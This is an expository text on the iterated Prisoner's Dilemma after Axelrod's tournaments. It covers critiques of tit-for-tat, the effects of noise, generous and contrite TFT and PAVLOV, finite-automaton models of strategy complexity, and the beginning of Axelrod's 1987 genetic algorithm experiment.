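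These results support Axelrod's emphasis on retaliation, since all three strategies answer defection with defection. They give less support to the rest of his advice. ALLD breaks his rule against defecting first, and GRIM never forgives. TFT and GRIM players cooperate throughout when they meet, so forgiveness makes no difference until someone defects.

Governments in a crisis resemble Axelrod's players less closely, but some evidence supports proportionate replies. Paul Huth examined 58 attempts between 1885 and 1983 to deter an immediate military threat. Matching the attacker's preparations raised the probability of success by 33% compared with doing less or more. Huth's result does not show that the two sides' payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

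### Which properties are necessary

Binmore went through the four properties in his 1998 review and kept only retaliation. Linster had reported that GRIM succeeded among two-state automata, which counts against forgiveness. Against niceness, Binmore cited simulations by Daniel Probst in which strategies that open with defection win in the long run.

TAT-FOR-TIT is the simplest strategy of this kind. Its opening defection works as a test for copies of itself, because two copies both defect in the first round and then cooperate. Since TFT and TAT-FOR-TIT can each keep the other out of an established population, Axelrod's rule against defecting first is good advice among TFT players but not among TAT-FOR-TIT players.

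The same example weakens the case for clarity. Binmore argued that a new cooperative strategy needs only to recognise copies of itself, and TAT-FOR-TIT does that without being easy for others to read. Retaliation also need not come from the victim when more than two people are involved. Binmore imagines three players, two of whom meet in each period while the third watches. If everyone expects a cheat's next partner to punish him, a newcomer has reason to cooperate from the start with people he has never met.

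Binmore nevertheless credited Axelrod with the important contribution of drawing attention to evolution as a way of selecting among the many equilibria of the folk theorem. By 1998 this was the standard approach in game theory. But a few simulations are poor evidence about which equilibrium evolution will select, because the result can depend on the starting shares of the strategies and on small changes in the process. Binmore and his colleagues ran half a million simulations of a simpler bargaining game before they trusted their conclusions.

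### Seven assumptions

Hoffmann examined that problem systematically in 2000. He identified seven assumptions in Axelrod's simulations and reviewed what happened when other researchers changed them.

| Assumption | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| How players decide and what they remember | Players need enough memory to respond to each other, but not enough to identify the last round |
| Which strategies are present at first | Cooperation needs enough conditional cooperators, though it can also evolve among defectors if new strategies appear |
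| Who meets and copies whom | Local copying and the freedom to leave a partner help; elimination contests hurt |
| How strategies spread | Conditional cooperation often evolves, but so does defection |
| Payoffs | Higher rewards for cooperation and a lower T generally help |
| Length of the game | If players can remember the whole game, populations tend to end in defection |
| Noise | Errors hurt TFT, and more forgiving strategies often do better |

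Local copying shows why such assumptions matter. In models by Martin Nowak and Robert May, players occupied squares on a grid, played their neighbours and copied the most successful one. Cooperators survived in clusters. Those on the edge met defectors, but copied the cooperators they saw doing well inside the cluster. In his own simulations, Hoffmann found that cooperation survived because players copied their neighbours, not because they played against them.

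He also pointed out that Axelrod had paired every program with its own twin, which favors cooperative programs because they do well against themselves. The effect was probably small in the second tournament, where the twin was only one of 63 opponents.

Hoffmann concluded that cooperation evolves in a wide variety of conditions through conditionally cooperative strategies in general, not TFT in particular. He was kinder to Axelrod than Binmore was because he thought the work was meant to find the conditions for cooperation, and because the 1984 book had already discussed five of the seven assumptions.

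Axelrod took a similar position in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*. He repeated his 1984 point that the best strategy depends partly on the one the other player may be using. He still called reciprocity "robust advice" for players who expect a responsive partner, favorable payoffs and a long enough future. For games in which mistakes are possible, he recommended adding generosity or contrition to TFT.

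## Errors and more forgiving rules, from 1985

In Axelrod's tournaments every program made the move it intended and saw the other's moves correctly. People and governments often act by mistake or misread what others do. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) gives the example of a South Korean airliner that strayed over the Soviet Union in 1983. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and the two superpowers traded angry responses in a short, sharp escalation.

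Game theorists call such errors noise and distinguish two kinds. In misimplementation, a player means to cooperate but defects, or the reverse. In misperception, a player makes the intended move but the other player sees the opposite one. Axelrod at first thought he had allowed for random errors by telling entrants that RANDOM would take part. He admitted in *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997) that he realised only afterwards that this dealt with neither kind.

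### What a mistake does to two TFT players

The Axelrod documentation's *Include noise* prints a short game between two TFT players who each make one mistake, shown here in bold:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TFT player | C | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Second TFT player | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | **D** | D | D |

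The mistake on move 4 starts an echo like the one between TFT and JOSS, with the players taking turns defecting. On move 8 the second player defects by mistake when it should have cooperated, and both players then defect until one of them errs again. Each ends with 22 points instead of 30. If the first player had cooperated by mistake on move 8 instead, both would have returned to cooperation.

Per Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that errors, however rare, drastically reduce TFT's performance. When errors occur, two TFT players average the same score in the long run as two RANDOM players.

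Only errors move two TIT FOR TAT players between joint cooperation, alternation and joint defection. Suppose each move goes wrong with a small probability ε. An error by either player turns joint cooperation into alternation, with a probability of about 2ε per move. Joint defection gives way to alternation at the same rate. During alternation, an error by the player who was about to defect restores cooperation, and an error by the other leads to joint defection, each with a probability of about ε. These rates balance when the pair spends a quarter of its time in joint cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in joint defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player then averages 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25 points a move, the same as two RANDOM players.

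The value of ε cancels out of this calculation. Rarer errors delay the decline but do not change where it ends.

Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1% chance of misperception, and TFT won again. This does not contradict Molander's result, which concerns how much two TFT players earn from each other, while a tournament ranks TFT against other programs that may lose more points to misperception. In a 200-move game with this much misperception, two TFT players average about 493 points each instead of 600. Two GRIM players average only about 300, because the first misperception leads to permanent defection. Axelrod similarly explained that TFT got into long echoes, but a second misperception often ended them, and many of the other programs were less forgiving.

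TFT thus won because few of its fourteen opponents recovered from errors any better than it did. The second tournament's field included programs that did recover better, such as k42r, and TFT fell to 28th in that field when Knight's team added noise. Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout had already found in 1991 that TFT did rather poorly in a computer tournament with noise. The most effective strategies in their tournament were generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did. In the rerun of the 1980 field, by contrast, programs did better if they cooperated somewhat less than their opponents.

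### How much to forgive

Axelrod had suggested two remedies in his 1984 book. A player could answer a defection with slightly less than an equal defection, or a player who had defected by accident could accept the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn. Researchers later called these generosity and contrition.

Generous TFT always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it cooperates with some probability q. The forgiveness has to be random because, as the mathematician Karl Sigmund (1998) points out in *The Social Life of Automata*, an opponent could exploit a regular pattern, as TESTER exploited TIT FOR TWO TATS by never defecting twice in a row.

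The best value of q is the highest one that gives the other player no reason to defect. Generous TFT responds only to the last move, so the three plans that decided whether TFT was collectively stable are again the ones to compare. In a very long game their averages per move are:

| Plan against generous TFT | Average per move | q = 0 (TFT) | q = 1/3 | q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R | 3 | 3 | 3 |
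| Alternate, defecting first | [T + qR + (1 − q)S]/2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Always defect | qT + (1 − q)P | 1 | 2.33 | 3 |

Always defecting pays no more than cooperating if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here. Alternation sets a stricter limit. A player who defects once gains T − R and, on returning to cooperation in the next move, loses R − S with probability 1 − q. This does not pay if (1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3. The recommended probability is the smaller of the two limits:

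q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)] = 1/3.

Molander had also arrived at one third, according to *Forgiveness Math*, a *Discover* article on this research. With q = 1/3, an error between two generous players causes two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. Between two TFT players, retaliation continues until the next error.

### TFT as a stepping stone

The calculation shows that a population of generous players does well, but not that natural selection would produce one. Sigmund and his former student Martin Nowak tested this in a simulation published in 1992. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs 1996), a review of the biological literature, describes the design. Each strategy consisted of two probabilities: p, of cooperating after the other player had cooperated, and q, of cooperating after the other player had defected. Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 strategies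 at random and added one close to TFT, with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01. All 100 started with equal shares of the population in an ecological simulation like Axelrod's. The games were infinitely long, so the opening move did not matter.

At first, the strategies closest to ALLD spread by exploiting those that forgave too much. They dominated for about 100 generations, while a few TFT-like players survived on the edge of extinction. Once the defectors had almost no one left to exploit, they earned little from each other, and the TFT-like players took over. By about generation 300, generous TFT had replaced the TFT-like players.

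The payoffs explain both changes. Generous TFT cannot start cooperation among defectors because it keeps forgiving them. With q = 1/3 it averages 0.67 points a move against ALLD, whereas ALLD players earn 1 from each other. The TFT-like strategy earns 0.99 against ALLD, which is almost as much. Among TFT-like players, however, the generous strategy does better. Noise reduces the TFT-like players' average against each other to 2.25 points, while a single generous player with p = 0.99 and q = 1/3 averages about 2.92 against them.

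The result depended on a TFT-like strategy being present from the start. In Nowak and Sigmund's first trials, on a laptop over Christmas, generous strategies always won, but only because Nowak's home-made random number generator was producing TFT too often. With a correct generator, ALLD won consistently. Two weeks later, they found by accident that adding TFT as 1% of the population reversed the outcome. Sigmund concluded that "it's good to have police but not to be police". The simulation therefore supports a narrower claim about TFT than Axelrod's, that it can open the way for cooperation among defectors but that more forgiving strategies then replace it in a noisy population.

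### Contrite TFT

Contrition works without forgiving the other player's unprovoked defections. Robert Sugden introduced the strategy in 1986, and it became known as contrite TFT. It has three states:

- **Content:** it cooperates, and stays content unless exactly one player defects.
- **Provoked:** it enters this state if the other player alone defected. It defects until the other player cooperates, and then becomes content again.
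- **Contrite:** it enters this state if it alone defected. It cooperates, even if the other player retaliates, and becomes content once it has actually carried out a cooperative move.

The table compares what happens when one of two contrite players, or one of two PAVLOV players, defects by mistake on move 2.

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite TFT, makes the mistake | C | **D** | C | C | C |
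| Contrite TFT, its partner | C | C | D | C | C |
| | | | | | |
| PAVLOV, makes the mistake | C | **D** | D | C | C |
| PAVLOV, its partner | C | C | D | C | C |

Both pairs are cooperating again by move 4. On moves 2 and 3 the contrite players each earn 5 points, one less than if nobody had erred. The PAVLOV player who makes the mistake earns 6, the same as without the mistake, and its partner earns 1.

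Sigmund compares the strategies by asking whether each is a norm, meaning that if everyone else follows it, no player can gain by departing from it, even right after a mistake. TFT is not a norm, because a player whose partner has just defected by accident earns 5 and then 0 by retaliating, as TFT requires, but 3 and then 3 by letting it pass. Contrite TFT is always a norm, because a player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment and the victim gains by delivering it. It is also as good as TFT at getting established among defectors, who can exploit it only on the first move.

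Contrite TFT has two weaknesses. It corrects only its own errors, so if an ordinary TFT player defects against it by accident, the two keep retaliating in turn until another error. It also copes badly with misperception. If one contrite player wrongly believes that the other has defected, it retaliates, and the other sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates too. Each believes its own defection is justified, so neither has a reason to be contrite and the retaliation continues.

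Axelrod saw the opposite failure, too much forgiveness, in a game he staged at a US-Soviet conference in 1988. The players were Sergei Blagovolin, a Soviet specialist in nuclear strategy, and Catherine Kelleher, an American professor who had worked on security affairs at the White House. Each move had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong, and only the player who made it knew whether it had. Kelleher defected on six of the nine moves and Blagovolin on four. He attributed most of her defections to error because he expected Americans, and women in particular, to be cooperative. She had expected him to think so and defected deliberately. She won 25 points to 15. Axelrod calculated that two contrite TFT players would have scored 27 and 22 with the same errors, so even Kelleher would have done better if both had played that way.

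### The case for PAVLOV

Nowak and Sigmund extended their simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). Strategies could now respond to both players' last moves, so each consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one after each of the payoffs R, S, T and P. Every run began with a population that cooperated half the time, regardless of the previous moves. A few players with a new, randomly chosen strategy arrived every hundred generations on average, and about 100,000 strategies appeared in each run.

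PAVLOV-like strategies ended up dominant in more than 80% of the 40 runs, though often only after a long time. In one run that Brembs describes, an ALLD-like strategy dominated until generation 92,000, when a TFT-like strategy invaded and was soon replaced by generous TFT. Still more forgiving strategies then drifted in, which let a GRIM-like strategy take over. TFT invaded again, but a PAVLOV-like strategy replaced it and lasted until the run ended at generation 10 million.

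According to the abstract, PAVLOV has two advantages over TFT: it corrects occasional mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators. If PAVLOV defects against ALLC by accident, it earns 5 points and so keeps defecting until another error occurs. In a long game with rare errors, PAVLOV defects half the time and averages 4 points a move, while ALLC averages 1.5. ALLC therefore cannot spread by chance through a PAVLOV population and open the way for defectors, as it can in a TFT population.

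Errors can protect cooperation as well as disrupt it. Robert Boyd pointed out in 1989 that errors expose differences between strategies that otherwise score the same, which lets selection act on those differences. Hoffmann cites the noisy version of Hirshleifer and Martinez Coll's simulation, in which ALLD and TFT drove ALLC to extinction.

ALLD exploits PAVLOV on every second move, so PAVLOV cannot invade a population of defectors until TFT or GRIM has reduced their numbers. Once PAVLOV is established, defectors earn an average of (T + P)/2 per move against it, while PAVLOV players earn R against each other. PAVLOV therefore resists ALLD in a very long game if 2R > T + P. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides equal 6, so PAVLOV is only on the edge of resisting.

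If future points count for even slightly less than present ones, ALLD earns more against PAVLOV than PAVLOV earns against itself, because ALLD collects its 5 before its 1. At w = 0.9, ALLD earns about 31.1 points, compared with the 30 that two PAVLOV players each earn without errors. The winner in the run that Brembs describes avoided this problem by cooperating after joint defection with a probability of 0.946 instead of 1. ALLD averages about 2.95 points a move against that strategy, while two copies of it average about 2.99.

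In another 1993 study, Nowak and Sigmund used only the 16 strategies that respond to the last round without randomness, except for small errors, and kept introducing a few players of each. No strategy won, and at some rates of introduction each strategy's share of the population fluctuated chaotically. When TFT became common, PAVLOV and a more generous strategy displaced it. A strategy that cooperated only after joint defection then invaded, followed by ALLD and GRIM, which TFT then replaced.

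### Wu and Axelrod's test

Axelrod wrote that the 1993 article made him feel "a little protective of tit for tat". PAVLOV had succeeded in infinitely long games among strategies that remembered only one round. Axelrod wanted to see how it would do against the more varied programs of his second tournament. Jianzhong Wu, a game theorist from Beijing who was working with him at Michigan, helped him rebuild the 63 programs on a Macintosh.

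Wu and Axelrod gave every intended move a 1% chance of coming out as its opposite. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions of the tournament, with games that again lasted 151 moves on average. Besides contrite TFT and PAVLOV, they tested generous versions of TFT and PAVLOV, which cooperated 10% of the times when the original would have defected. This rate is well below the theoretical limit of one third. The lower rate exposes a player to less exploitation, but an error between two generous TFT players leads to an average of nine retaliations, compared with two at a rate of one third.

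They then ran an ecological simulation for 2,000 generations, starting with equal shares of all 67 strategies.

| Added strategy | Score against the 63 programs | Ecological simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Generous TFT | Higher than all 63 | Early success, then decline |
| Contrite TFT | Higher than all but 5 | 97% of the population by generation 2,000 |
| Generous PAVLOV | Lower than 48 | Below one in a million by generation 100 |
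| PAVLOV | Lower than 55 | Below one in a million by generation 100 |

In further tournaments with noise between 0.1% and 10%, generous TFT and contrite TFT always did well, and both versions of PAVLOV did badly. Generous TFT did slightly better than contrite TFT at the lower noise levels and slightly worse above 1%.

The two reciprocating strategies changed places in the simulation because their opponents changed. The programs of 1980 had no special provision for errors, so a strategy benefited from forgiving their errors as well as correcting its own. As the programs that handled errors badly died out, the survivors increasingly corrected their own errors. Contrite TFT then needed to correct only its own, which it did at once and without tolerating deliberate defection. Harrington's program, which had come eighth in 1980, again prospered for a few hundred generations before declining.

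Binmore objected that the simulation could not settle whether PAVLOV was a good strategy. Adding four strategies to Axelrod's 63 was not enough to move the population to an end point that included PAVLOV. He thought this showed nothing about other starting points, from which PAVLOV might take over.

The objection is sound for the simulation, and it applies equally to contrite TFT's 97%. It does less to defend PAVLOV, because PAVLOV had already done badly in the tournament, where shares play no part. With Axelrod's payoffs, PAVLOV would also be vulnerable to ALLD even in a population almost entirely of PAVLOV players. A higher reward for joint cooperation, with 2R clearly above T + P, would remove that weakness, but Wu and Axelrod tested only the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

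Their choice of noise also favoured contrite TFT. Every error in their test was a misimplementation, which a contrite player can detect in its own moves and correct. They did not test misperception, the kind of error that leaves two contrite players punishing each other.

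## Strategies as finite automata, from 1985

Axelrod's tournaments had no penalty for complexity. They scored a program of 77 statements by the same rules as TFT, which had four or five. In the mid-1980s, economists studying the repeated game asked what would change if complicated strategies were harder to use than simple ones. To answer this, they represented strategies as finite automata and measured complexity by the number of internal states.

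### Counting states

The economist Herbert Simon had argued since the 1950s that economic theory should allow for the limits of human reasoning, which he called bounded rationality. Standard theory lets a player choose any strategy, and in a long game the number of strategies is enormous. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, points out that the number of strategies in a hundred-round Prisoner's Dilemma has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. In 1981 the game theorist Robert Aumann suggested restricting players either to finite automata or to strategies that recall a limited number of past rounds.

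Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite rationality and interpersonal complexity in repeated games*, gave a reason for counting states. The smallest automaton that can carry out a strategy has one state for each different way the strategy can continue after a possible history. TFT needs two states because, after any history, it either cooperates or defects next, and from then on copies its opponent's previous move. A strategy that punishes each defection for exactly three rounds needs four.

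The number of states is a poor measure of complexity for some strategies. An automaton that defects only on move 200 needs a separate state for each round, whereas a Fortran program needs one variable. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, who first used the measure in this setting, called it "fairly naive".

### A price on each state

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) assumed that each player's payoff is reduced by a tiny amount in every round for every state in the player's machine, used or not. The reduction represents the effort of following a complicated rule, not the effort of finding a good one. It is so small that players prefer a machine with fewer states only if the average payoffs over an endless game are equal. Each player chooses one machine, and a pair of machines is a solution if neither player would gain by replacing their own, at the start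 or at any later point in the game.

Two TFT players do not meet this condition, as their averages with Axelrod's payoffs show:

| Machine played against TFT | States | Average per move |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2 | 3 |
| GRIM | 2 | 3 |
| ALLC | 1 | 3 |
| ALLD | 1 | 1 |

If both players use TFT, each would switch to ALLC, which earns as much against TFT with one state fewer. But the best reply to ALLC is ALLD, which earns 5 a move. Two GRIM players have the same problem. In both pairs, the threat to defect deters the other player from defecting, but neither player ever has to carry it out, so each can save a state by dropping it.

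Rubinstein proved that joint cooperation cannot be the outcome of any solution. The only possible outcomes are that both players always defect, or that they take turns exploiting each other in any proportion that gives each an average payoff above P.

The proof relies on the fact that in a solution both machines repeat a cycle that uses all their states. If Row defects unexpectedly, Column's machine can only move to a state it also visits in normal play, and Row can continue from that point in the cycle. Rubinstein showed that if the cycle contains any joint cooperation, some series of unexpected defections raises a player's average.

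Taking turns exploiting each other survives because the defecting state also serves as punishment. Suppose Row's machine starts by defecting and switches to its cooperating state only when Column cooperates. It then cooperates for one round, whatever Column does, and returns to defecting. Column's machine is the same but starts in the cooperating state. Each player alternates between 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5. If Column defects when it is her turn to be exploited, Row's machine keeps defecting. Column needs both her states, because ALLD would earn her only 1 a move and ALLC only 1.5. The turns can also be unequal, as in the solution where Row exploits Column three times for every time she exploits him, and he averages 3.75 to her 1.25.

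### Why cooperators may have to defect first

The result changes if players cannot replace their machines after choosing them. Abreu and Rubinstein studied this version in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1988), where cooperation is possible again, but only after some initial defection.

TAT-FOR-TIT, whose copies defect once and then cooperate, is the simplest illustration. The opening defection does not lower a player's payoff in an endless game, because one round does not affect a long-run average. A player could save a state by switching to ALLC, but the other machine defects until its opponent does, so it would defect against ALLC forever. The player must therefore keep the defecting state to start cooperation, and can then also use it to punish.

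Whether one opening defection is enough depends on the payoffs. Rubinstein's were 3, 2, 0 and −1 for T, R, P and S:

| Machine played against TAT-FOR-TIT | States | Average, Rubinstein's payoffs | Average, Axelrod's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-FOR-TIT | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ALLC | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| ALLD | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, ALLD does as well against TAT-FOR-TIT as TAT-FOR-TIT does against itself, and it has fewer states, so two TAT-FOR-TIT machines are not in equilibrium. The same tie made PAVLOV a borderline case in resisting defectors, since PAVLOV differs from TAT-FOR-TIT only in its first move. A longer opening breaks the tie: if each machine defects twice before cooperating, and returns to the start after any departure from the pattern, ALLD averages only (5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.33, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

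Abreu and Rubinstein's 1988 equilibria generally open with a long run of joint defection, which Hernández and Solan suggest in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2014) could be read as a "signal of strength". This opening does not work in Rubinstein's 1986 game, where players can change machines during play. Once two TAT-FOR-TIT players are cooperating, neither needs its defecting state any more, so each will drop it. Rubinstein compared this to social institutions and human abilities, which tend to decay without regular use. The 1986 model therefore better suits players who can revise their strategies during the relationship, such as a government that can disband an idle army. The 1988 model is a better fit for inherited behaviour.

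Rubinstein and Abreu also found that the average payoffs possible in equilibrium all lie on the two diagonals of the payoff table. With Axelrod's payoffs, either both players get the same average, anywhere from 1 to 3, or their averages add up to 5 and neither gets less than 1. The folk theorem allows far more, including averages of 4 for Row and 1.5 for Column, which result when both cooperate in odd rounds and Row alone defects in even rounds.

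That bargain fails because Column cooperates in every round. To check that Row defects only when he is allowed to, she needs one cooperating state for odd rounds and another for even rounds. She can merge them into a single state that accepts either move and still earn 1.5, but then Row can defect every time without being punished. In equilibrium, whenever one player's move changes, the other's must change too, so that neither keeps a state only to count rounds.

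### Populations of machines

A machine that defects once and then cooperates forever, no matter what the other player does, earns exactly what TAT-FOR-TIT earns against TAT-FOR-TIT. Both machines have two states, so they are equally complex if only states are counted. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, also counted the transitions that let a machine react to its opponent. By that measure, the machine that never reacts is simpler, so players give up their threats, and only constant defection survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

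In an evolving population, the same machine can spread by chance among TAT-FOR-TIT players because it scores the same as they do. ALLD can then exploit it, just as ALLD exploits ALLC after ALLC has drifted into a TFT population. In *In defense of DEFECT*, Volij (2001) used a similar machine, one that plays as the incumbents do but ignores its opponent's moves, to prove that ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable machine when ties in payoff go to the machine with fewer states. Without this tie-breaking rule, Suspicious TFT could drift into an ALLD population. The rule prevents this because Suspicious TFT has two states and ALLD has one.

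*Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1991) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a modified definition of stability. A population of TAT-FOR-TIT players was viable, and in general the only viable outcomes were those that maximise the players' total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means cooperation in almost every round.

The two definitions differ in when complexity counts. Suppose a few GRIM players enter a population of ALLD players. GRIM loses the first round to ALLD, but both average 1 in the long run, while two GRIM players average 3. If GRIM's share of the population is ε and each state reduces a player's payoff by c per round, GRIM averages 1 + 2ε − 2c and ALLD averages 1 − c, so GRIM does better if ε > c/2. The standard definition assumes that newcomers are so rare that even a tiny c outweighs their gains from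 meeting each other, so GRIM cannot invade. Binmore and Samuelson compared complexity only when payoffs against the whole mixed population were equal, which lets GRIM invade.

Which order of comparison is right depends on whether the share of newcomers or the cost of complexity is smaller. Volij objects that the modified definition implies a strange jump in preferences, because a player may prefer a simpler machine when there are no newcomers but a more complex one when there is any chance of meeting a newcomer. A machine that is stable under the modified definition need not be a best reply to itself.

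Volij also tested ALLD in a different model, where players could use only machines up to some fixed size. In each period they looked at a sample of the machines others had just used and chose a best reply to it. With probability one, everyone ended up using ALLD. Schlag (1993) found more support for TAT-FOR-TIT in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, where each state had a cost and future points counted for less. ALLD was again the only pure strategy that was stable without conditions, but Schlag also singled out TAT-FOR-TIT for cases where certain other strategies had to be present at the start.

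### Machines chosen at random

All the equilibria so far assume that each player uses one definite machine, which the other can plan for exactly. Hernández and Solan let players choose a machine at random and imposed a small but positive payoff penalty for each state. Together, these changes restore the folk theorem. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than P. Adding a small penalty alone does not change Rubinstein and Abreu's result, while random choice alone adds at least some new equilibria.

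Their machines begin with a long run of joint defection, go through a long fixed sequence of cooperation and defection, and then settle into the cycle that produces the desired payoffs. To save states, the cycle reuses a few from the fixed sequence, and these must accept either move from the other player. A player who knew which states they were could depart from the agreement there without punishment. But they are chosen at random, and each wrong guess sets off the long run of defection again. Searching for them and surviving the punishments takes extra states, and the search would gain too little to justify adding them. If adding states had no disadvantage, a player could build a machine large enough to find them.

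The proof works, but its machines are hard to regard as models of limited reasoning. In Hernández and Solan's main example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the players repeat a six-round cycle with average payoffs of about 1.17 and 3.17. The conditions in their proof require each machine to have more than 25 million states.

### A limit on states when the last round is known

Rubinstein's game has no last round. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, studied the game with a last round, and limited how many states a machine may have instead of penalizing each one.

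Two GRIM players who face each other for 200 rounds, as in Axelrod's first tournament, earn 600 points each. A player who defects only in the last round against GRIM earns 602, but GRIM cooperates in every round until then, so the player can't tell the round from GRIM's moves and needs 200 states to count the rounds. With a limit of 199 states, the best a player can do by defecting is to start in round 199, which earns 594 + 5 + 1 = 600, the same as cooperating throughout. Joint cooperation in every round is then an equilibrium, although backward induction rules it out for players without a limit on states.

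Cooperation can survive even if the machines have enough states to count the rounds. In Neyman's construction, the players choose their machines at random and begin with a short exchange of moves that works like a password. Each must answer the other's sequence correctly, or the other player defects for the rest of the game. A machine that can answer every possible sequence has too few states left to count to the end. A player could prepare to count after one sequence, but would gain only a couple of points if that sequence came up and lose most of the benefits of cooperation if another did.

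As Neyman later stated the theorem, for any whole number k and any long enough game, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average is within 1/k of R, provided that both players' limits on states lie between the kth root and the kth power of the number of rounds. For k = 10 and Axelrod's payoffs, that means an average of at least 2.9. The limits stop mattering only when they grow exponentially with the length of the game. Players can then use any strategy, and constant defection is again the only equilibrium outcome. Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extended the result to two-player repeated games in general.

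The theorem shows that even a very generous limit on players' capacity stops backward induction from ruling out cooperation. Players with limited capacity still might not cooperate, because constant defection remains an equilibrium. Limited capacity is a doubtful explanation of the cooperation seen in laboratories. Counting ten rounds takes only ten states, so people who cooperate for most of a ten-round game have enough memory to do it. They may not be reasoning backwards from the last round.

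## Axelrod's genetic algorithm, 1987

In Axelrod's ecological simulation, the 63 programs of the second tournament could spread or die out, but no new program could appear, so TFT had to outdo only the strategies that people had thought of submitting. In *Evolving New Strategies*, Axelrod (1987) let the strategies themselves change. He began with random rules and bred each generation from the more successful ones, using recombination and mutation. The rules first played against a fixed set of opponents and then, in a later version, against each other.

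Axelrod used the genetic algorithm, a search method that the computer scientist John Holland had developed at the University of Michigan, where Axelrod also worked. Holland first described it in the 1960s and set out its theory in a 1975 book, according to Mitchell and Forrest's *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993). The method represents each possible solution to a problem as a string of symbols, comparable to a chromosome. It starts with a population of random strings, scores each one, breeds a new population mainly from the better ones and repeats. Engineers use it for problems such as circuit design, which have too many possible solutions to check. Axelrod wrote that nobody had used it in game theory before.

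### How a string becomes a strategy

Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, explains the coding with players who remember only one round. With the player's own move first, the last round must have been CC, CD, DC or DD. A strategy needs one reply to each, so four letters in that order describe it completely, apart from its opening move:

| String | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Strategy |
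|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCCC | C | C | C | C | ALLC |
| DDDD | D | D | D | D | ALLD |
| CDDD | C | D | D | D | GRIM |
| CDCD | C | D | C | D | TFT |
| CDDC | C | D | D | C | PAVLOV |

New strings arise in two ways. Crossover cuts two parent strings at the same place and swaps the ends. ALLC and ALLD never respond to their opponents, but cutting them after the first letter produces two offspring that do. One is CDDD, which is GRIM, and the other is DCCC, which defects only after joint cooperation. Mutation changes a letter at random. Changing the third letter of GRIM produces TFT, and changing the fourth produces PAVLOV.

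Axelrod's players remembered three rounds. Each round can go four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a strategy needs a gene for each. The first three moves have no complete history behind them, so six more genes record the moves that the player assumes both sides made in three imaginary rounds before the game. That makes 70 genes in all, which allow 2⁷⁰ different strings, or about 10²¹. A computer that had checked 100 of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4%. Many of the strings are equivalent, because some genes apply to histories that the other genes prevent. A string that always cooperates, for example, never uses the genes for histories in which it defected.

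Any fixed order of the 64 histories will do. Benilov (2006), in *The Application of the Genetic Algorithm to Game Theory*, a master's thesis that rebuilt the experiment, used a numbering in which each defection in the last three rounds adds a certain amount:

| | Own defection | Other player's defection |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | 16 | 32 |
| Two rounds ago | 4 | 8 |
| Three rounds ago | 1 | 2 |

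The total plus one gives the position of the gene that holds the next move. Suppose the player defected alone three rounds ago, the other player defected alone two rounds ago, and both cooperated in the last round. The total is 1 + 8 = 9, so the player makes the move in the tenth of the 64 positions. If that move is C and the other player cooperates too, the oldest round drops out of the history and the total becomes 2, so the player next makes the move in the third position. In this numbering TFT is 32 C's followed by 32 D's, because which half of the string applies depends only on the other player's last move.

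### Fifty generations against eight opponents

To score the strings, Axelrod used eight programs from the second tournament as opponents. A rule's results against these eight accounted for 98% of the variance in tournament scores. They include the five representatives from his 1980 analysis. A string's score was 110.55 plus its points against each opponent multiplied by a weight, which Benilov lists:

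| Representative | Weight |
|---|---|
| REVISED STATE TRANSITION | 0.157 |
| Graaskamp and Katzen's program | 0.151 |
| Robert Adams's program | 0.119 |
| TRANQUILIZER | 0.088 |
| ADJUSTER | 0.058 |
| SLOW-NEVER | 0.049 |
| TESTER | 0.049 |
| FINK | 0.046 |

Mutual cooperation throughout with all eight would earn 453 points from each game and a score of about 435. TFT scored 428. It cooperated almost fully with seven of them and did badly only against ADJUSTER, which varies its rate of defection to exploit the other player. Given the weights, TFT must have scored more than 100 points below 453 in that game.

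Each run went as follows:

1. The computer generated 20 random strings.
2. Each string played 151 moves against each of the eight representatives, which came to about 24,000 moves for the whole population.
3. Each string received a number of matings that depended on its score: 1 + (score − population average)/standard deviation, or none if the result was negative.
4. The computer paired the chosen strings at random, and each pair had two offspring. Each offspring's string underwent one crossover and half a mutation on average.
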